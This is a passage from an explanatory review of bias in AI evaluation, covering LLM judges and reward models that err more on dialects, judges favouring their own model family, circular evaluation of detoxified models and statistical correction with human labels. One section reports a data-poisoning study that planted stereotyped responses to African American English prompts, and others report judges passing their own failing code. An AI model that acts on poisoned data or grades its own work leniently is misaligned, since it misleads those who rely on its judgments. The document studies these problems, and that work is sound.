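The measure of consistency between a standard language and its dialect compares how often the judge is right in each, so it doesn't reflect which mistakes the judge makes. A judge could be right half the time in both, but miss insults in the standard variety and raise false alarms in the dialect. Its consistency would be 100%, even though it treated dialect speakers much more harshly. The study's measure of consistency across languages, one minus the variance of accuracy, can be just as misleading. One judge, a version of Mistral NeMo, scored 98.75%, even though its accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across languages.

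Reward models also act as judges, since they score answers during a language model's training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They also tested the models after using rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language, their name for African American English. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the dialect. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One reward model correctly scored a refusal highest when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that revealed a PIN.

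Some of the drop may be due to the translations. Speakers of the dialect rated the output of one translation tool only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. All 17 models scored the mainstream English answers higher than the translated versions. On texts people had written in both varieties, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score, so these results don't settle the question either. Mire and colleagues' evidence that reward models make more mistakes in the dialect is better than their evidence that the models generally score it lower.

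Newer and larger models still show a preference for standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured continuations in standard English even after text in African American English. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect. The study tested how models continue a text, so it only gives reason to suspect that judges built on them have a similar bias.

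*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested language models as judges that choose the better of two answers. When both answers were in the same language, the judges did better in European languages than in African ones, especially on cultural subjects. When the languages differed, they favoured answers in major languages. A chatbot that replied in a user's own language could therefore score worse than one that replied in English. This may be partly because language models favour text they find easy to predict, but that did not fully explain the result.

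Guard models have similar trouble, as Qwen3Guard's HateCheck results for Hindi showed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many relied on a single judge.

### A toxicity classifier and a judge on the same prompts

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used both a classifier and a language model to study the effects of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. They trained small language models on ordinary instructions and up to 200 poisoned examples, each pairing a prompt in African American English with a response that expressed a stereotype about Black people. The classifier, Detoxify,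 scored the models' responses to prompts in that dialect and in standard English. GPT-4o judged only the responses to African American English prompts, checking them for ten stereotypes and rating their bias from 1 to 5.

Detoxify and GPT-4o gave very different results for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After the model was trained with 50 poisoned examples among 15,000 ordinary ones, its toxicity figure from Detoxify was 0.88 in both dialects, while the highest figure for any model in the study was 66.1. But GPT-4o found stereotypes in 38% of the model's responses to African American English prompts. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to catch politely worded stereotypes, such as a suggestion that someone is lazy. A researcher who used only Detoxify would probably have concluded that the model was harmless and treated both dialects equally.

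The 38% is hard to interpret, though. GPT-4o did not judge responses to standard English prompts, so its results can't show a gap between dialects. The rate also barely depended on the amount of poison, at 34% with four poisoned examples and 42% with 200. The results don't include an unpoisoned version of this model, so it may already have been producing stereotypes, or GPT-4o may have reported some that weren't there. GPT-4o's prompt listed stereotypes about Black people to look for and included the user's message in dialect, either of which could cause false positives. GPT-4o had also written the poisoned examples, so it was looking for stereotypes like those it had produced. Human ratings of a sample from both dialects would help separate these explanations.

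### Whether judges favour their own kind

An LLM judge from the same developer as the model it judges may have learned from the same data and could miss the same problems. Because of this risk, Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, used a regard classifier instead of an LLM judge when they compared chatbot responses to different dialects. The classifier also makes errors.

Studies of answer quality provide direct evidence that judges favour related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare pairs of answers, none of which the judge had written itself. One could measure favouritism by checking whether a judge supports its own family more than the others, but some families simply write better answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge seemed heavily biased and the Yi judge almost unbiased. The researchers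 therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

same-family lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

The Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama judges each favored answers from their own model family. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, where support is the share of comparisons an answer wins, with ties counting as half. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Adjusting for human ratings of the answers did not reduce the effect, though the two raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Familiarity may explain much of the effect. On average, judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

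Judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether computer code met requirements that a program could check. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, it overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was stricter with its own medical answers than with other models' answers. Majority votes by judges from five model families reduced self-preference in a test of instruction-following, but didn't eliminate it. Hiding the author's identity may help even less. It removed only about 8% of the bias in another medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*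 (2026).

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises an objection to findings of self-preference. The questions a model answers wrongly tend to be hard for it, so it will also have trouble judging answers to them. It may then approve its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, rather than because the answer is its own. The paper proposes comparing how often the judge approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves equally bad answers from a model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

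None of these studies tested judgments of social bias. If the same leniency applies there, it will mainly affect comparisons between models, because a judge that misses more of the biased text from its own family will make that family look fairer. When researchers compare two groups within one model's output, the leniency may apply equally to both and only shrink the gap. Comparing a model before and after a fairness intervention is riskier, since the intervention could make its text more or less familiar to the judge.

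### How well judges agree with people

Some language model judges agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge labelled whether 90 chatbot responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rate 100 responses on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student 80% of the time and as the other 62%, while the students matched each other only 56% of the time. These results are encouraging for subjective questions, but the samples are small, and agreement with two students is weak evidence that a judge agrees with the people a text is about.

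Newer judges also seem more robust. The two judges in FABLE that Google and OpenAI released in 2026 changed only about 2% of their verdicts under combined noise, and Google's Gemma-4-12B is fairly small. But a newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well models can tell whether another model's reasoning mentions a particular factor, and GPT-4.1-mini agreed more closely with human raters than the newer GPT-5.2-pro did.

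Even a judge that agrees with most human labels may overestimate how much harmful text a model writes when such text is rare. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched 86.4% of the human labels on 7,838 texts written by language models. It flagged 92% of the hateful texts, but the published counts imply that it also flagged about 18% of the harmless ones. Nearly half of this collection was hateful. If the error rates were the same for a model whose output was 1% hateful, the judge would flag about 18.5% of the output, and only one flag in 20 would be correct. To correct the 18.5% estimate, researchers would need human labels for a sample of that model's output.

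## Circular evaluation of detoxified models

Circular evaluation means judging an intervention with a tool whose errors also shaped it, which makes a detoxification study harder to trust. It happens most directly when researchers use the same classifier to detoxify a model and to evaluate it. Welbl and colleagues did this when they filtered training data with Perspective and then scored the resulting models with Perspective.

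An evaluation can also be circular when one classifier is used to detoxify the model and another to evaluate it, if both were trained on the same labelled comments and so tend to make the same mistakes. Detoxify, for example, was trained on datasets released by Jigsaw, which also develops Perspective, so it provides only a weak check on Perspective.

Circularity can arise even when nobody uses a classifier to build anything. Suppose researchers try many methods over several years, and publish and build on the ones that score best on one tool. Some of those methods will have scored well because they happen to suit the tool's errors. Perspective could easily have had this effect, since it was the standard tool for so long. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) still used it to measure toxicity in the year of Perspective's closure. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field came to define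 toxicity, in practice, by one system's threshold, but they acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative. Selection over time is hard to test, partly because researchers rarely publish the methods they abandon.

### The argument in three premises

Hartmann and colleagues' worry is that a model which inherits a classifier's biases will score well on that classifier, because the standard contains the same biases. The argument has three premises:

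1. The classifier makes systematic errors.
2. The intervention learns these errors or selects for them.
3. The final score doesn't reveal them.

Audits support the first premise well. Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text that names certain groups or uses certain dialects, and to miss abuse that contains no slurs. If the errors were random, an intervention would have no pattern to learn.

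The other two premises are certain to hold when researchers use a classifier as an output filter, which discards any text the classifier flags. For example, the invented classifier flags 78 of 1,000 continuations and misses 10 of the 50 toxic ones. After filtering, 922 texts remain, and 10 of them (1.1%) are toxic. If the same classifier then scores those 922 texts, the measured toxicity is exactly 0%, and it would be 0% however inaccurate the classifier was.

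A filter can also create a gap between groups that its own classifier can't detect. Suppose 4% of a model's texts about group A and 4% of its texts about group B are abusive. The classifier catches 80% of the abuse of group A but only 30% of the abuse of group B, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts about each group. After filtering, 0.8% of the texts about group A and 2.9% of those about group B are abusive, but the measured rate is 0% for both because the classifier flags none of the remaining texts.

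Most interventions are less direct than this. A model trained on filtered data still generates some text that the classifier flags, so it isn't guaranteed a good score. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model learned the classifier's errors and whether its score fails to reflect them.

### Scoring better by mentioning a group less

A detoxified model's score can improve a great deal without any change in how toxic its text is. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic. The classifier wrongly flags 20% of texts that mention a certain group and 2% of other texts. If m is the share of texts that mention the group, then

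measured toxicity = 20% × m + 2% × (1 − m) = 2% + 18% × m

When half the texts mention the group, measured toxicity is 11%, even though the model writes no toxic text. If an intervention cuts mentions to a tenth of texts, measured toxicity falls to 3.8%. The intervention only makes the model write about the group a fifth as often, but it appears to remove about two-thirds of the toxicity. Writing about the group less often is itself a harm if members of the group want to use the model.

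This could also happen with an independent classifier that had the same bias. Circularity makes it more likely, because a classifier that over-flags texts about a group also removes too many of them when it filters the training data.

Researchers can detect this effect by scoring texts that mention the group separately from those that don't. In the example, the classifier flags 20% of texts that mention the group and 2% of the others both before and after the intervention, so neither rate improves. Separate rates are less helpful if the intervention also changes how the model writes about the group. The model might learn to use only the words for the group that the classifier is unlikely to flag, which would lower the rate for texts that mention the group as well.

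### What the classifier and the human raters found

The study by Welbl and colleagues is the main historical test of the argument because it reports both classifier scores and human ratings for several interventions. They tried three ways of detoxifying a model with 1.4 billion parameters that was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages.

The training filter removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The output filter generated up to four continuations of each prompt and returned the first one that scored below 0.01 on a separate classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third method, PPLM (plug and play language model), uses a small classifier of the language model's internal activity to adjust that activity during generation and make the text less toxic.

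The researchers used a separate classifier for the output filter to avoid filtering and grading with the same tool. They built it by training BERT, a general-purpose language model, on Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset, and it was 96.8% accurate. PPLM's small classifier was trained on another set of comments that Jigsaw had released. So the training filter used the same classifier as the evaluation, and the other two methods relied on labels from Jigsaw, which built that classifier.

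The table shows the probability of toxicity, as scored by Perspective on 25 continuations per prompt. The last column shows how closely Perspective's scores followed the human ratings, on a scale where 1 means both rank the texts in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
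| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The best earlier method, PPLM applied to GPT-2, had scored 0.49 on toxic prompts and 0.17 on non-toxic ones, so the combined methods improved on it by factors of 6 and 17. Without any prompt, the probability of toxicity with all three methods combined was 0.00. Welbl and colleagues suggest that they had exhausted the metric. The output filter lowered Perspective's scores more than the training filter did, although only the training filter used Perspective, so sharing a classifier with the evaluation did not determine which method scored best.

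To check whether the text had become less toxic, the researchers had people rate 300 continuations from each model. High toxicity scores were rare after detoxification, so the researchers included more high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to compensate. They also used continuations of up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences. With the usual limit of 20 tokens, a continuation can stop in the middle of a word, and a classifier may score the fragment as a swear word.

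Welbl and colleagues found that people also rated the detoxified models less toxic, and that the average human rating fell largely in line with Perspective's. This is a strong reply to the circularity argument, because people would have seen no improvement if the interventions had only exploited Perspective's errors.

Other studies support the reply. *DExperts* (2021) tested a method that steers a model during decoding using other models trained on toxic and non-toxic text. Because of Perspective's known biases, the researchers also ran a human evaluation with 120 non-toxic prompts. In 960 pairwise comparisons of continuations, crowd workers judged the method's output less toxic more often than that of each of four alternatives, including PPLM and the original GPT-2. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested a method that changes a model's stored knowledge.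 According to a safety classifier, the number of unsafe responses in English fell from 84 to 7. Two human annotators found a slightly larger drop, from 88 to 3.

Circularity therefore weakens a detoxification result but does not invalidate it. These ratings make it likely that average toxicity really fell, but they are weaker evidence of the exact size of the fall or of differences between groups. The human raters were also not fully independent of the classifier, because Welbl and colleagues adapted their rating instructions from the ones Jigsaw had written for Perspective's annotators. The raters could therefore have had some of the same blind spots.

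### What still scored high after detoxification

Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 for toxicity, its average score stayed at around 0.85 for every model, but the average human rating fell towards zero as detoxification became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective still flagged were harmless. They included an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95, and a description of a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90.

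Identity words were also common in the high-scoring continuations. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations from the original model and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5. The share of these high-scoring continuations containing "muslim" was 3.9% before filtering and 11.7% after. By removing other kinds of toxic text, the filter seems to have made identity words far more common among the high-scoring continuations.

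The 30.2% is not a false positive rate, because the filtered model was still writing some real abuse of gay people. One of the researchers read 50 of the texts as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, so between a third and two-thirds were probably harmless. That is enough to make a comparison between groups unreliable.

False alarms make up a larger share of any classifier's flags when toxic text becomes rarer, so these false positives do not prove circularity. The correlations in the table are not clear evidence of it either. They fell from 0.49 to about 0.30 with stricter training filters, but the correlation was 0.49 again with all three methods combined. That last figure is a poor test because the sample contained only three texts in the highest band of scores.

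Circular evaluation is worst at detecting toxic texts that the classifier scores low. An intervention guided by a classifier removes what the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, so the toxic text that remains tends to be the kind the classifier misses. To find it, people have to read texts that the classifier scored as harmless. Welbl and colleagues drew 35% of their sample from texts that scored below 0.25. They report how well human ratings and scores correlated within that band, but this correlation doesn't measure how much toxic text Perspective missed.

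### Two dialects, two answers

The comparison between dialects can depend on whether a classifier or people score the output. Perspective gave the model with the strictest training filter worse toxicity scores after African American English prompts than after White-aligned ones, but people rated its output slightly less toxic on average after the African American English prompts.

Perspective also gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of the prompt tweets in African American English and 15.4% of the others. If a continuation copies the style of its prompt, any bias Perspective has against the dialect would also affect the continuation's score. Nobody rated the tweets by hand, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

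The human ratings are too few to settle the matter. After filtering, the rating for White-aligned English fell by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.045, so even that fall could be due to chance. Welbl and colleagues also didn't tell the raters which dialect the prompts were in, which they acknowledge can affect such ratings. They argue that because a language model has no identity, it can't safely use slurs that a group has reclaimed, even if members of the group can.

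### What detoxified models can no longer write

A toxicity rating, whether from a person or a classifier, covers only the text a model has produced, so it can't show that the model has become worse at writing about a group. Detecting that decline requires measuring coverage, which is how well a language model can still predict or produce text about a group or in its dialect.

Researchers usually measure coverage with the model's loss on existing text. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives probability p(text),

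loss per token = −(1/n) ln p(text)

A lower loss means that the model predicts the text better. Perplexity expresses the same information as e raised to the power of the loss. Some texts are harder to predict than others for any model, so Welbl and colleagues compared loss gaps:

loss gap = loss of the detoxified model − loss of the original model on the same text

This correction matters for dialects because the original model's perplexity was already about twice as high on tweets in African American English (a loss of 5.53) as on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77). African American English makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents, which probably explains much of the difference.

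The training filters increased the loss for every group, but more for African American English than for White-aligned English, and more for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors. The original model had predicted the two sets of sentences about actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Of four ethnic groups in the United States, Hispanic Americans had the largest increase, although the original model had predicted sentences about them best. Detoxification therefore introduced new differences between groups.

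Such low filtering thresholds help to explain this. Only 0.6% of C4's documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more, meaning they were more likely toxic than not, but the strictest filter removed 78% of all documents. Welbl and colleagues note that Jigsaw recommended thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 for moderating comments, and had focused on reducing bias in high scores. A threshold of 0.05 relies on differences between low scores, where a word such as "gay" could easily decide whether a document stays in.

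The filtered model learned from less than a quarter of the documents and became worse in general, so some of the damage may have had nothing to do with bias. On a test of predicting words that depend on a long passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A model less than a third of its size, trained on the unfiltered data, scored 41.9%. Any such loss of quality might be greater for a dialect that is rare in the training data. To separate this from the effect of Perspective's errors, researchers could train another model on a random 22% of the documents and compare the loss gaps.

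### Dialect and identity in four detoxification methods

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested the second premise more directly. They detoxified a version of GPT-2 in four ways, all based on labels from Civil Comments:

- DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM adjusts the model's internal activity with a toxicity classifier.
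- GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on the labelled comments.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores lowest.

They measured the perplexity of the detoxified models on three sets of non-toxic tweets. The first was in White-aligned English, the second contained the same messages in African American English, and the third mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African American English.

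Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and White-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English, and this ratio rose to an extreme of almost 400 with GeDi at its strongest tested setting. For their other comparisons, Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting than GeDi's default, because the default made perplexity nearly infinite.

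Perplexity can't measure the effect of output filtering, which leaves the model unchanged, so the researchers also had crowd workers compare continuations. They used the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. Three people compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but workers preferred the detoxified text for relevance, fluency and style less often when the prompt was in African American English than when it was not. They chose GeDi's continuations as more on-topic half as often for African American English prompts as for the others. Welbl and colleagues found almost no loss of quality in their human ratings, but they did not compare dialects in that part of the study.

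Xu and colleagues blame the biased labels, because a model trained to avoid text labeled toxic also learns to avoid the dialect and identity words that often appear in that text. As an example of the possible effects, they mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

This is good evidence for the second premise, because the pattern appeared with several methods and grew with the strength of detoxification. But it doesn't prove that the labels were the cause. The comments differ from tweets in other ways, and African American English may be further from the language of the comments. A better test would be to repeat the experiment with less biased labels and check whether the difference shrinks. The size of the effect is also uncertain because Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which tweets were toxic. This would have excluded harmless tweets that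 Perspective scored as toxic, and detoxification may well have damaged the model's predictions of those tweets the most.

### Why a small loss gap can hide a large bias

Large, unequal loss gaps suggest that an intervention has harmed some groups more than others. Small gaps don't show the opposite. Welbl and colleagues prove this for an output filter that accepts each text x with probability c(x) and tries again whenever it rejects one. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of writing the text, and let Z be the share of all texts that the filter accepts. The filtered model then writes x with probability

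p_filtered(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

Suppose the filter accepts even the texts it dislikes most with some small probability ε. Then c(x) is at least ε. Since Z can't be more than 1, dividing by it can't make the result smaller, so p_filtered(x) is at least ε × p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens gives

loss gap ≤ −(ln ε) / n

If a filter's classifier rejected all but one in 100 million texts about women, the model would almost never write about women. Yet ln(10⁻⁸) is about −18.4, so the loss gap would be at most 0.18 for a text of 100 tokens and at most 0.018 for a text of 1,000 tokens. By comparison, the strictest training filter increased the loss by 0.17 on the web pages that Perspective rated least toxic.

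The loss gap stays small because the filter acts once on a whole text, whereas the loss is averaged over all the text's tokens. For a filter that keeps the best of four continuations, Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits between 0.09 and 0.13 for every gender and ethnic group. A badly biased classifier could also have produced these small, seemingly fair figures.

The same caution applies to training filters. A new model trained to imitate the filtered output perfectly would have the same small loss gaps, and it would not write about women either. Removing texts about women from the training data would have much the same effect. Counting how often a model mentions each group when the prompt leaves the subject open would be a more direct measure. For the original model, 0.7% of continuations contained the word "gay". The corresponding figure for the filtered model would help show whether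 its score improved partly because it wrote about gay people less, as in the example with the falling mention rate.

### Checking one classifier with another

To address these problems, recent detoxification papers often rescore their results with a second classifier. How much this helps depends on where the second classifier comes from.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) detoxified models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They looked for features that respond to profanity and insults, reduced their influence while the model was writing, and scored the output's toxicity with Detoxify. For one version of the method, they tried the features one at a time and reported the one that reduced toxicity the most, which made that part of the evaluation circular.

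Goyal and colleagues checked Detoxify by scoring the output of one randomly chosen configuration with Perspective. The two classifiers' scores had a correlation of 0.91, and they concluded that their findings were not an artefact of the detector. The correlation doesn't establish this, because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, and the two classifiers could agree because they make the same mistakes. Since only one configuration was checked, it is also unclear whether Perspective would have found the same improvement from one configuration to the next.

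The study also shows why toxicity scores need a separate measure of quality. At the strongest settings, the toxicity of a small GPT-2 model's output fell almost to zero, but Goyal and colleagues found that nearly all of the text was incoherent when they had GPT-4o-mini rate its fluency. Those settings would have looked best if the study had measured only toxicity.

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, made a more thorough check. Their method trains a model on synthetic text that an ordinary language model finds likely and a deliberately toxic one finds unlikely. They used Detoxify to choose the settings for each method and then to grade the results. They tuned and tested on different prompts, which prevents a method from fitting particular prompts but not from fitting Detoxify's errors. They then rescored every method with Perspective. The table gives the probability of toxicity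 for LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta, on the kinds of group that the methods had trained on:

| Method | Detoxify | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LM-Steer | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| DExperts | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| UniDetox | 0.29 | 0.14 |

UniDetox came first with both classifiers, but its lead over the next best method shrank from 0.16 to 0.05. LM-Steer, which modifies the model's representations of words, changed places with DExperts, although the difference between them on Detoxify was small enough to be noise. LM-Steer reduced toxicity by 19% as measured by Detoxify and by 55% as measured by Perspective, so even two related classifiers can give very different estimates of the size of an effect.

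All three methods did proportionally better on Perspective, which Lu and colleagues had not used for tuning. If tuning on Detoxify had inflated the results, one would expect the methods to do proportionally better on Detoxify. The ranking also held for another model, Falcon-7B, where DExperts had the lowest toxicity according to both classifiers. These comparisons give little reason to think that tuning was the main source of the improvement, though errors shared by both classifiers could still have affected the results.

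For this purpose, a second classifier is independent if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. We can test this by checking how often both classifiers flag texts that people have judged harmless. Suppose each wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts about a group. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag the same text about 4% of the time. If they learned the same mistakes from the same labels, the figure could be as high as 20%. A correlation between their scores on all texts doesn't test independence, because the scores will agree whether both classifiers are accurate or both have the same bias.

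In the output filter example, the filter reduced true toxicity from 5% to 1.1%, while its own classifier measured a fall from 7.8% to 0%. A second classifier with the same error rates but independent errors would measure a fall from 7.8% to 4.8%. This understates the improvement, because classifier errors shrink measured differences. But the second classifier's score can't improve just because the filter removed the texts that the first one flags.

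*TIDIER* (2026), a study of detoxification for image generators, comes closer to an independent check. The researchers rescored the same images with three other evaluators that had different training sources and categories of harm. The absolute scores varied, but each evaluator ranked the methods in much the same order as the original classifier, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. This is better evidence than agreement between Detoxify and Perspective. However, because the evaluators use different categories of harm, a disagreement between them might come from their definitions rather than from an error.

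Classifiers can share a bias even when different people labelled their training data. Hartmann and colleagues note, for example, that both Perspective and academic classifiers flag African American English too often. A second classifier with the same bias as the first could confirm that detoxification lowered a model's overall toxicity and still show the same false difference in toxicity between dialects.

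## Correcting classifier-based estimates with human labels

People who label a sample of the same texts can measure a classifier's mistakes, including those a second classifier might repeat. Once researchers know how often the classifier misses toxic texts and flags harmless ones, they can use the measured rate of toxic texts to estimate the true one. People need to label only this sample, called a calibration set, and the classifier scores the rest.

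### Working backwards from the measured rate

Let r be the measured rate and π the true rate. In the earlier equation for the measured rate, collecting the terms that contain π gives

r = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π + (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

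The numerator removes the false alarms. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it reverses the shrinkage that errors cause. The formula cannot be used if J is zero, because the classifier's flags then carry no information.

In the earlier example with groups A and B, 1% of texts about each group were toxic after the intervention, but the classifier reported 2.78% for A and 6.74% for B. Its sensitivity was 80% for both groups, and its specificity was 98% for A and 94% for B. The corrected rates are

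A: (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 1%

B: (0.0674 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.0074 / 0.74 = 1%

The false gap disappears only because the correction uses each group's own specificity. If the researchers had pooled the two groups' labels and used the average specificity of 96% for both, the estimates would have been −1.6% for A and 3.6% for B. The estimate for A is impossible, and the gap of 5.2 percentage points is larger than the 4.0 points in the classifier's uncorrected results. The pooled correction subtracts the same false-alarm rate from both groups, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by 0.76, which widens it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate in a similar way, and has a version that lets those rates vary between kinds of output.

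A one-point error in group A's specificity is also enough to determine which group seems to be treated worse. If the researchers put it at 97%, A's corrected rate becomes −0.3%, and group B seems to be treated worse by 1.3 points. If they put it at 99%, A's rate becomes 2.3%, and A seems to be treated worse by about the same amount. To know each group's specificity to within one point, with 95% confidence, they would need labels for about 750 harmless texts about A and 2,200 about B.

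The formula suits the toxic fraction better than the probability of toxicity. With 25 continuations per prompt, the earlier classifier, which has a false positive rate of 4%, could wrongly flag about 64% of harmless prompts. Even if it flagged nearly every prompt with a toxic continuation, J would be about 0.3 for prompts, compared with 0.76 for single texts. The correction would then magnify every error in the inputs.

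### A test on generated faces

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this kind of correction on image generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. They call a generator fair if it produces each category of a trait, such as gender, equally often. Normally, a classifier counts the images in each category. To check the classifier, they had online workers label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators. They also collected labels for about 2,000 more from Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts.

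Women made up 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% put the share at 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. It recognised 94.7% of the women and 98.3% of the men. The researchers' method, CLEAM (classifier error-aware measurement), uses the same formula as Rogan and Gladen's:

(0.610 + 0.983 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1) = 0.638

This reduced the relative error to 0.62%. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval of 60.2% to 61.8% excluded the true value, and generating more images would only have narrowed it around the wrong figure. With the least accurate gender classifier, the correction cut the error from 17.13% to 0.93%.

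The results for Stable Diffusion are closer to the problem of rare toxicity, because only 18.6% of the images showed women when the prompt asked for the face of "an individual". The classifier was 98.7% accurate on average, but its estimate was 20.3%, a relative error of 9.14%. This was mainly because most of the images showed men, and it misclassified 2.5% of them as women. The corrected estimate was 18.7%.

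Three earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 2.35%, 0.32% and 0.75%. Teo and colleagues point out that these are all smaller than the smallest error they found for StyleGAN2. This is a good reason to doubt the improvements, but it doesn't refute them. If the classifier's error rates were the same for the old and new generators, much of the error would cancel when the two were compared, but the papers would need to show that the rates were the same.

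Classifier errors can also distort an unfairness score at both ends of the scale. In *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo and Cheung (2021) simulated generators by sampling from labelled photographs. A perfectly fair generator received an unfairness score above zero, and a completely one-sided generator looked less unfair than it was. The StyleGAN2 classifier would label 48.2% of the images as women if a generator produced exactly half.

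CLEAM is a strong precedent because Teo and colleagues could compare its estimates with the truth. They measured the classifier's error rates on real photographs, however, and checked that these were close to the rates on generated faces. For text, error rates measured on human writing may not carry over to generated text. In a small check by Gehman and colleagues, Perspective agreed with people less often on machine-written text than on web documents. CLEAM also computes its intervals as if the error rates were known exactly, which is reasonable only when the calibration set is very large.

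### How uncertain the corrected rate is

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Suppose the classifier scores n texts, and the calibration set contains h harmless and t toxic ones. Then, approximately,

variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/h + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/t ] / J²

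The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The paper also makes small adjustments for samples with few labels. Running the classifier on millions of texts shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on how many texts people have labelled.

When toxicity is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because π² is tiny and (1 − π)² is close to 1. Suppose people label 1,000 random texts about group A after the intervention and find 10 toxic ones. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of the sensitivity, but the standard error of the corrected rate is still 0.59 percentage points, and most of that comes from the 990 harmless texts. If half of the 1,000 texts were toxic, as in many test collections, the standard error would rise to 0.80 points.

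The paper has a rule for dividing labels between the two kinds of text. After a pilot with around ten of each, it sets

h / t = (1/r − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate)

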